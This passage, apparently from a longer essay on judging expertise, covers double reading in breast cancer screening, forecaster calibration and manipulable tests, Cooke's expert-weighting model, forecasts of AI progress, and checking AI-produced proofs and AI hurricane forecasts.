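That figure is too high for judging the readers, because 2,504 of the cancers were found only at the next screen, typically three years later, and many of them would not have been visible earlier. If we leave those women out and assume that neither reader had flagged any of them, one reader missed 19 per cent of the remaining cancers, the other missed 16 per cent, and just under 10 per cent were missed by both, which gives a correlation of about 0.46. The correlation would be higher if the readers had flagged some of the women we left out. Part of it does not come from shared habits, because some cancers that appear before the next screen do not show on the mammogram at all, so any reader would miss them.

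Quinn and colleagues also compared ways of measuring agreement. The two readers made the same decision for 93.6 per cent of women at their first screen and 97.2 per cent of women who had been screened before. These figures are high partly because most women are easy to clear. Of the 26,929 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both wanted to recall only 47 per cent. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement and is also used to compare wine judges, was about 0.62 for both groups. The researchers think it unsuitable for screening because it depends heavily on how common recalls are. Kappa was higher for women with cancer than for women without, even though the readers agreed less often about the women with cancer.

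### Who decides when they disagree

The programme needs a rule for cases where two readers disagree, and the rule matters as much as the readers. Suppose that each reader misses 25 per cent of cancers and wrongly recalls 4 per cent of healthy women, and that the correlation between the two readers' mistakes is 0.5 for both kinds. (In the English data, readers wrongly recalled about 4 per cent, with a correlation of 0.56.) Suppose also that an arbitrator reviews only the cases where the readers disagree, and recalls 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 30 per cent of those without.

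| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| Recall if either reader asks | 84.4% | 94.1% |
| Recall only if both ask | 65.6% | 97.9% |
| Arbitrator settles disagreements | 80.6% | 96.8% |

Recalling a woman if either reader recommends it catches the most cancers, but sends more healthy women for tests. Requiring both to recommend it has the opposite effect. Arbitration can improve on a single reader in both respects, but only if the arbitrator can tell the disputed cancers from the disputed false alarms. An arbitrator who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would return sensitivity to exactly 75 per cent and specificity to 96 per cent, the same as a single reader, so the programme would have paid for a second reader without improving accuracy.

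Dutch researchers measured the trade-off in a programme that recalled a woman if either reader recommended it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. When the two readers worked without seeing each other's decisions, the programme recalled 3.3 per cent of women and had a sensitivity of 83 per cent. The researchers later had a third reader rule on the disputed cases. Following those rulings would have reduced recalls to 2.2 per cent and sensitivity to 76 per cent.

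Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, found that arbitration typically reduced recalls by between 18 and 41 per cent, compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flagged. They could not establish how many cancers it missed. In one study, researchers had no follow-up for 58 per cent of the women the arbitrator had cleared. Another clinic recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, whatever the arbitrator decided. This tested the arbitrator well, because it showed whether the women he would have sent home had cancer, as well as those he would have recalled. The reviewers objected that it made arbitration futile as a way of sparing women tests. The clinic's results covered only one arbitrator and four months.

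Women whose cases had gone to arbitration or consensus were much more likely to develop cancer before their next screen than women whom both readers had cleared. One reader had already seen something suspicious in those women's images, so the difference does not by itself show that the arbitrators judged badly. But it suggests that a programme looking for avoidable mistakes should start with the disputed cases.

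Some programmes prefer a group discussion to a single arbitrator, partly because they believe a group will miss fewer cancers. Hackney and colleagues found no evidence for this. In an experiment with test cases, groups chose recall for 74 per cent of disputed cases and arbitrators for 53 per cent, but an analysis of British screening found that groups recalled fewer women than arbitrators did. One reader may also dominate a group discussion, and others may say what they think colleagues want to hear. One research team avoided discussion and counted votes instead.

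### What the second reader added in England

In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), the English researchers Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues measured what a second reader adds. They used a year of routine data from 33 screening centres to follow 805,206 women through the first reading, the second reading and arbitration.

| Whom the programme would recall | Women | Share of all screened |
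|---|---|---|
| Everyone the first reader flagged | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Everyone either reader flagged | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Those left after arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The programme found 7,055 cancers, of which the second reader alone had spotted 627, or 8.9 per cent. That is about 0.8 for every 1,000 women screened, within the range of 0.3 to 1.1 given by Dinnes and colleagues. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) found a similar gain in part of the Netherlands, where a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 but also raised recalls from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent.

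The English programme, by contrast, recalled 5,432 fewer women than the first reader alone would have. In the studies behind the European guideline, recalls were slightly higher under double reading, though the estimate is uncertain. The guideline's panel noted that double reading tended to increase recalls when both readers were very experienced. The English readers were experienced too, so the difference may come from how strict the arbitrators were.

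The comparison with a single reader is somewhat generous to double reading. The first readers knew that a colleague would look at the same images, and might have read them differently alone. Arbitration also sent home some women with cancer whom a single reader would have recalled, and their cancers are not among the 7,055. The tables in Quinn and colleagues, who used part of the same data, suggest how many there might be. At least one reader flagged 3,931 of the women who were eventually diagnosed with cancer, but the programme found only 3,539 cancers at that screen, so at least 392 of the flagged women were diagnosed later. Some of them had probably come back for tests that found nothing, and some of the cancers may have developed later in a different place. Even so, the number is large enough to offset a good part of the second reader's contribution.

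Of the cancers that only the second reader found, 30.5 per cent were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0 per cent of the rest. The invasive cancers among them were smaller, averaging 14.2 millimetres instead of 16.7, were less often aggressive and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find cancers this early, but doing so also raises the risk of *overdiagnosis*, finding a cancer that would never have caused the woman any trouble. She may then have surgery and radiotherapy that she did not need. Gommers gives a general estimate that up to 10 per cent of cancers found at screening are overdiagnosed, and the share is plausibly higher among those that only a second reader notices.

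Nobody can tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, because doctors treat nearly all of them. But if second readers found only harmless cancers, the number that surface between screens would stay the same. In the studies pooled for the European Commission, that number fell from 220 to 172 per 100,000 mammograms, while cancers found at screening rose from 460 to 497. The two changes come from partly different sets of studies, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they still suggest that many of the extra cancers would soon have become apparent. The guideline's panel found no estimates of the effect on deaths. Its 20 voting members could not agree on the size of the benefit, so they voted. Ten called it small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

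### Keeping the readings independent

A second reader who knows what the first one decided may go along with it. English centres differ in whether they let the second reader see the first reader's decision. If the first reader chooses the "blind" setting, the software shows that a colleague has entered an opinion, but not what it was.

Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second reading across 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 69.8 per cent of the time if blinded and 74.7 per cent if not. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3 per cent of the time either way. Second readers apparently deferred to a colleague only when the colleague had recalled the woman, so in a programme that arbitrates only disagreements, some doubtful recalls never reach the arbitrator.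 Centres with blinded readers recalled slightly fewer women (3.96 instead of 4.16 per cent), and a larger share of the women they recalled had cancer (22.1 instead of 20.6 per cent). Sensitivity was about 82.5 per cent in both.

Blinding may not explain the whole difference between the centres. First readers, who had no earlier reading to copy, also recalled fewer women at the blinded centres, so those centres may have differed in other ways.

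The Dutch programme that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged had a bigger problem. Its sensitivity was 83.1 per cent with blinding and 75.5 per cent without. Under that rule, a second reader who copies a recall changes nothing, because the woman would be recalled anyway. If influence explains the gap, second readers must have been clearing women they would otherwise have recalled. Dutch readers therefore seem to have deferred when the first reader saw nothing wrong, which the English readers did not do. Either way, copying makes the readers' mistakes more alike, and a programme that wants two opinions should collect both before anyone compares them, as the California wine judges did by scoring in silence.

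Blinding cannot remove mistakes that two readers make for the same reasons, such as similar training or tiredness at the same point in a batch. A large English trial, the source of the data in the studies above, tried to counter tiredness by having the second reader go through each batch in reverse order, so that the two would be most alert for different women. According to Gommers, reversing the order brought no significant improvement.

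Another approach is to pair readers who make different mistakes. Gommers describes an experiment that tried all 10,395 ways of dividing 12 radiologists into six pairs. The best arrangement was more accurate than single reading, but the worst was no more sensitive. British guidance recommends pairing experienced readers with inexperienced ones, and those who recall many women with those who recall few. Most programmes pair whoever is available. Researchers have also suggested pairing readers who search the image in different ways, but few programmes have the eye trackers needed to identify them.

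### Checking the readers

A second reading checks a judgement about one woman, but a programme also needs to know how well its readers perform. England requires each reader to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. This keeps readers in practice and provides cases for measuring their performance, since the programme finds cancer in about 43 of every 5,000 women. Chen and colleagues found that experience helps. Among women recalled by readers with more than ten years' experience, 17.5 per cent had cancer, compared with 14.9 per cent for readers with five years or less.

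Britain also tests its readers on cases with known answers. In the PERFORMS scheme, they judge sets of 60 difficult cases already settled by biopsy or later screening, and receive confidential reports comparing them with their colleagues. Sixty ordinary mammograms would contain a cancer only about half the time, so the organisers include many cancers in each set. Even with 20 cancers in a set, a reader who catches 80 per cent in the long run will often score anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. As with a chick-sexing examination that uses too few birds, the organisers can therefore use a single set to identify a seriously weak reader but not to rank the competent ones.

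Readers may also behave differently in a test because they know that no patient depends on the answer and that cancers will be common. Gommers quotes the researchers Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans: "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it." A reader who does well on a set full of cancers may still overlook them in ordinary work, where only about one case in a hundred is a cancer.

Screening programmes learn about false alarms sooner than they learn about missed cancers. A woman who comes back for tests usually gets an answer within weeks, but when a woman gets a clear result, the programme has to wait to see whether she develops an *interval cancer*, one diagnosed before her next screen is due. In the Netherlands, screening found 6,303 cancers in 2024, and about 2,200 more a year appear within two years of a clear result, so by this measure the programme misses about one cancer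 in four.

The count of interval cancers depends on how well a programme follows women up. Cooper and colleagues had to treat women with no follow-up data as free of cancer, so their sensitivity estimate of about 82.5 per cent may be too high. The count also includes cancers that readers could not have found, because they grew quickly after the screen or were hidden by dense tissue. According to Gommers, experts who re-examine the earlier mammograms see signs of the disease in 17 to 58 per cent of interval cancers and consider 14 to 35 per cent to have been missed. The ranges are wide partly because experts must judge what counts as visible, and they already know that the woman had cancer.

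Interval cancers are more useful for judging a programme than for judging one reader. At the Dutch rate, the 5,000 women a reader sees in a year will have about 13 interval cancers over the next two years, and experts reviewing the cases would blame the readers for perhaps two to four. Chance could easily double or halve a number that small, and the reader would share the blame with a second reader who had cleared the same women.

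## When a good record can be relied on

A breast screening reader may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, if at all, while a trainee chick sexer could have an instructor check the bird immediately. The sexer therefore builds up a record faster and also has a better chance of becoming good.

### Which trades allow skill

By the early 1990s, psychologists held two opposite views of experts. Those who studied decisions had found experts poor, but had mostly tested people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had been impressed by experts whose subject matter doesn't change, such as physicists. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups disagreed because they had studied different kinds of task. His list of good performers included livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors and chess masters, and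 his list of poor ones included stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

Shanteau then listed what the good performers' tasks had in common. These experts judged objects more often than human behaviour, the objects did not change during the examination, similar cases recurred, and the experts found out how well they had judged. Their trades also expected some errors, which may have helped because people who are allowed to be wrong can count their mistakes.

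*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, reduced such lists to two conditions: the situation must contain cues that reliably go with the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. The two conditions follow from Herbert Simon's view, which both accepted, that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer.

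The expert need not be able to name the cues. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and drew out a set of signs. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Share prices, by contrast, probably have no such cues, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted the price.

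The four trades meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | How does the expert learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a chick | Yes, mainly the shape of the bead | From an instructor or an opened bird, almost at once |
| Rain tomorrow | Yes, though some uncertainty remains | From a gauge, within a day or so |
| Rain in eight days | Very weak ones | From a gauge, just as reliably |
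| Medal for a wine | For faults, yes; for quality, nobody can check | Only from other judges |
| Cancer on a mammogram | For many cancers, but not all | Within weeks after a recall; up to years later after a clear result |

Forecasters looking eight days ahead get excellent feedback but can learn little from it. A fine wine may well have features that a judge could learn to recognise, but nobody can tell the judge that a wine given gold yesterday should have been given silver. Robert Ashton's *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) compared wine judges with professionals in medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology, and found that, on average, the wine judges were less consistent and agreed less with one another.

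Inconsistency can spoil a judgement even when the judge has the right idea. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that approximated the weight they gave to each of 11 test scales. When he tested the clinicians and their formulas on new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Such a formula contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, so its advantage must come from applying the same weights every time. In a later review of 136 comparisons between human and mechanical judgement, mostly in psychology and medicine, the mechanical method was more accurate in 63, the humans were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65.

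Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease, which would have made his record look excellent. A track record is evidence of skill only if the judge does not influence the outcome, and anyone relying on one has to verify that separately.

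The expert's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he understood each new candidate. Reputation is little better. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how they and their colleagues would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was good, but their rankings were poor predictors of the results.

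### Passing a test without knowing anything

If an institution can't rely on an expert's confidence or reputation, it has to examine the expert's record, and some measures of a record are easier to satisfy than they look. For example, a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day, even though these forecasts have no resolution, meaning they don't distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

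That forecaster still needs to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that even this is unnecessary. They treated forecasting as a game against an opponent, "Nature", that chooses the weather and may try to make the forecasts fail.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game because Nature can work out each day's forecast in advance. Nature makes it rain when the forecast is below 50 per cent and keeps it dry otherwise, so each number the forecaster uses is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

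The forecaster can avoid this by choosing partly at random, so that Nature knows the odds of each forecast but not which one will be chosen. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a fairly simple method, outlined below.

1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each number, keep a tally of how many more rainy days, or how many fewer, have followed it than it implied.
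2. Rain cannot have followed "0 per cent" too rarely or "100 per cent" too often. Somewhere between them there must therefore be two neighbouring numbers such that the lower has had too much rain, or just enough, and the higher too little, or just enough.
3. Announce one of those two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error in proportion to the sizes of the two errors.

Suppose the forecaster has said "40 per cent" on 20 days and it rained on ten of them, which is two too many. The forecaster has also said "50 per cent" on 20 days, and it rained on six of them, which is four too few. Under the rule, the forecaster next says "40 per cent" with probability 2/3 and "50 per cent" with probability 1/3.

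If it rains, a forecast of 40 adds 0.6 to a surplus of two, and a forecast of 50 takes 0.5 off a shortfall of four. Large errors matter more, so each change counts in proportion to the error it affects. The expected harm is 2/3 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.80 and the expected benefit is 1/3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.67, a net loss of 0.13. If it stays dry, the harm is 1/3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.67 and the benefit is 2/3 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.53, also a net loss of 0.13. An opponent who could choose the weather would therefore gain nothing by picking one over the other. The small loss comes from the ten-point gap between the two forecasts, and a one-point gap would reduce it to about 0.013.

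Over a long run, the observed frequencies therefore end up close to the stated ones, whatever the weather does, even though the forecaster has never looked at a weather map. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the remaining error for methods of this kind shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes about four times as many forecasts.

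Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the impostor can also pass a very wide class of cleverer tests. The class includes any rule for deciding "pass" or "fail" from the forecasts and the outcomes, provided that the rule passes someone who announces the true probabilities, which seems the least one could ask of a fair test.

The argument uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If Nature had to reveal in advance the chances by which it would produce the weather, the forecaster could announce those chances and pass, because the test passes anyone who reports the true chances. Roughly, the theorem shows that in a contest of this type, when both sides may randomise, it makes no difference who has to commit first. So there must also be a random way of forecasting that is very likely to pass even if Nature reveals nothing. *Many inspections are manipulable*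 extends the result to tests that run for ever, as long as a true expert always passes and the test meets a technical condition that excludes only very strange rules.

These theorems depend on what the examiner can see. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that some tests cannot be passed without knowledge, but that such tests must use predictions conditional on data that have not yet arrived. A forecaster with a full theory of the weather can say what Friday's chance of rain would be after a dry Thursday and after a wet one, but someone who only issues each day's number never has to make these conditional predictions.

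Comparing two forecasters is easier. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), showed that if one of two rivals knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison will pick out that person unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives the chance of rain as 80 per cent on half the days and 20 per cent on the rest, while the other always says 50. Both are calibrated. When the likelier outcome happens, the first forecaster gave it 1.6 times the probability the second did (0.8/0.5). When the less likely outcome happens, the ratio is 0.4 (0.2/0.5). In a typical 30 days, the likelier outcome happens on 24 and the less likely on six, so the month's weather is about 320 times (1.6²⁴ × 0.4⁶) as probable on the first forecaster's numbers as on the second's. However, the comparison will still favour one forecaster if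 neither knows the true probabilities.

Another way around Sandroni's result is to make the strategy for passing hard to compute, since his proof shows only that one exists. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra, in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), constructed tests that an informed forecaster passes easily but that an ignorant one could pass only by solving problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

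For most institutions, the practical way to judge a record is to score resolution as well as calibration. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* (2023) that expertise should be judged by the Brier score, which reflects both, because anyone can make their calibration error as small as they like, but resolution, which means sorting days into groups with similar outcomes, takes knowledge. They also give a procedure that corrects another forecaster's calibration as the forecasts come in, without losing any of the information in them.

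Judging forecasters by the Brier score avoids Sandroni's theorem only by giving up his condition that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities should pass. Suppose an office passes anyone who scores below 0.20. If the weather were a series of coin tosses, a forecaster who knew this and said 50 per cent every day would score 0.25 and fail. A low Brier score over many forecasts is good evidence of knowledge, but a high one may mean either that the forecaster is ignorant or that nobody could have predicted the events any better. Only a comparison with other forecasters of the same events can help to tell which.

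### Whether the record carries over

Even when a record reflects real knowledge, it shows skill only on the kinds of questions it covers. Kahneman and Klein thought it normal for professionals to be skilled in only part of their work. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good with unpaid invoices may be much worse at detecting fraud. Chick sexers who rarely made mistakes in a hatchery did poorly when judging from photographs. Experts and those watching them find it hard to see where the skill stops.

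A good average can hide areas where judgments are less reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched the outcomes, but in some of the most consequential areas they were off in a consistent direction.

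Forecasts of AI progress show what can happen when people with excellent records move to a new subject. "Superforecasters" have about as good a record in geopolitics as any forecasters. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Later research found that they kept performing well over several years, which luck alone would not explain.

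In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer events that could be used to score their accuracy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 questions with known outcomes. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these earn 0.95 and 0.84 on the Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

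Four years later the gap had not closed. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

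The experts' lead was too small to make them reliable. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

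Subject experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. People who work on a technology seem to expect more of it, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less so. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from enthusiasm that happened to be right.

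Todd's comparison also provides less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because nearly all of them depended on how fast AI would improve. Anyone who guessed too low about that was wrong about both benchmarks and revenue, so the 18 months are closer to one hard test than to dozens of separate ones. Todd says his own early forecasts were too low because he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and he often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one.

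Superforecasters may have had a similar difficulty, for a reason connected with their success. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. If most geopolitical questions are like that, a tournament rewards people who are slow to expect upheaval. The same habit leads to errors when the subject is changing fast, and their earlier record would not have revealed this weakness.

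AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says the next problem is to find out how quickly that success declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust more. When it compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters did not lean towards high or low estimates, so their record gives an institution no reason to prefer either. Nobody will know for decades which estimates were nearer the truth, so the result does not show that long-range judgement is worthless.

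### Weighting experts by what they got right

Some institutions need answers to questions on which experts have no track record, such as how likely a volcano is to erupt or a reactor component to fail. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed a way to use records even for these questions. In his "classical model", each expert answers *seed* questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not, and *target* questions, whose answers nobody knows. The experts' results on the seed questions determine how much weight the analyst gives their answers to the target questions.

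For every question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has only a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These divide the possible values into four bands, which for a well-calibrated expert should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. If *p* is the expected share in a band, *s* the observed share and *N* the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

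*D* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Cooke approximates it with the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise avoid surprises by making every range enormous. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen minimum gets no weight.

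Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and the minimum is 0.05. The information scores are invented for the example.

| Expert | True answers in each band, lowest to highest | *D* | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 64% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Carla | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 36% |

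Ben gives the narrowest ranges, but six out of ten true values fall outside them, when nine should have fallen inside. Even without the minimum, he would have had less than 1 per cent of the weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds and information scores rarely do, so experts don't gain weight by giving ranges that are too narrow.

Now the analyst asks about a target, the chance that a dam will overflow in the next 50 years. Ana's answers imply 10 per cent, Ben's 80 and Carla's 30. The equal-weight average is 40 per cent. Cooke's weights give 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 30, or about 17 per cent.

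In the example, ten questions are enough to show that Ben is poorly calibrated, but they give little reason to prefer Ana to Carla. Carla's results differ from Ana's by a single question, where the true answer fell in Carla's lowest band instead of the one above the middle. Had it fallen in the higher band, her calibration would have equalled Ana's, her weight would have been 60 per cent instead of 36, and the estimate for the dam would have risen to 22 per cent.

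Cooke's supporters at first judged the method mainly by how well the weighted combination did on the seed questions. This favored the method, because the same questions had set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and tested the combination on the one left out. Its advantage over equal weights became much less convincing. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against the method, because leaving out a question that Ben got badly wrong raises Ben's weight in the combination that is then tested on that question.

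Abigail Colson and Cooke tried to settle the matter in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 studies done since 2006. Cooke's weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. They then set the weights with 80 per cent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 times.

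Cooke's combination won on Cooke's own measure, which multiplies calibration by information. On the held-out questions, it was about twice as informative as the equally weighted combination, but its calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Someone choosing between options that are close together may want its narrower ranges, but someone deciding how high to build a dam, for whom an unpleasant surprise would be far worse than a vague answer, might reasonably prefer equal weights. Simple averaging is a strong alternative. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median forecast improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, without anyone having to know which forecasters were good.

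Holding back seed questions also cannot test what matters most, whether accuracy on the seeds carries over to the targets, because both halves of the divided set are questions whose answers somebody could look up. The targets are often rarer, further off or more extreme, and an expert may be good at the seeds but not at the targets. Analysts therefore try to choose seeds as close to the targets as they can, such as last year's readings from the same volcano, but deciding how close is close enough also takes expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute will have a partial test in 2030, when its next set of questions resolves and it can check whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

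## Scoring AI systems against known answers and outcomes

How far a score can replace an understanding of an AI system depends on how soon and how often people find out whether its answers were right. AI systems now do work ranging from mathematical proofs, which a computer can sometimes check within a day, to forecasts of the next decade, which may take years to check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

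On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by an AI model. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method is likely to beat the standard approximations even slightly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, looked at it that night. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, Aaronson (2026), reproduces text messages in which she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The proof relied on a new construction that she described as "alien craziness". According to Aaronson, humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs yet.

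Mathematicians could accept this proof anyway, because it came with a version for the proof checker Lean. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier checked results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so a prover can't assume the conclusion without detection.

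An AI model that writes proofs in Lean doesn't need a track record, because Lean checks each proof that people want to use. A hatchery, by contrast, tests a chick sexer on 500 chicks to predict how the sexer will do on the next thousand. A proof that passes Lean's check can be trusted even if the same model failed on every other problem that week.

Somebody still has to check that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose a researcher wants to prove something about every even number above 2, but mistakenly writes "every even number above 2 and below 1". No such number exists, so any claim about such numbers is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof a line or two long. A reader would notice this mistake at once, but might miss one buried in a long chain of definitions.

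A committee of physicists faced a milder version of the problem when it reviewed OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, but that it is harder to establish whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof-checking software is not designed to detect.

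Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject. Many of the October results had no Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Anyone who wants to use an unformalised result must either find a mathematician to read it or rely on the model's record. The results with Lean proofs are an imperfect guide to the rest, because they may have been easier to formalise.

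### How AI weather models earned their place

Forecasters can check a weather forecast against the outcome within days, and they can do this many times a year. Conventional computer forecasts start from current conditions and solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. AI weather models start from similar data but apply patterns learned from decades of past weather. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then at the US National Hurricane Center, said researchers were still working on ways to help forecasters understand why a model gives a particular answer.

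The center adopted AI forecasts in stages, without that explanation. Its director said in FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool* that it would take in and evaluate AI forecasts in 2025. It had not yet included them in the consensus, the blend of models its forecasters rely on. Forecasters began using AI models in operations in late June 2025. In 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

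The evaluation was the one every other model gets. Every six hours, forecasters predict where a storm will be at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct the storm's actual path and measure how far off each forecast was. They compare models only on forecasts that all of them made, so no model benefits from sitting out the hard storms. They also score a baseline that uses only the storm's current behaviour and the habits of past storms. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors, in nautical miles, for the Atlantic in 2025:

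| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | Baseline | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 88.8 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 191.0 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 293.5 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 377.2 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 428.8 | 59 |

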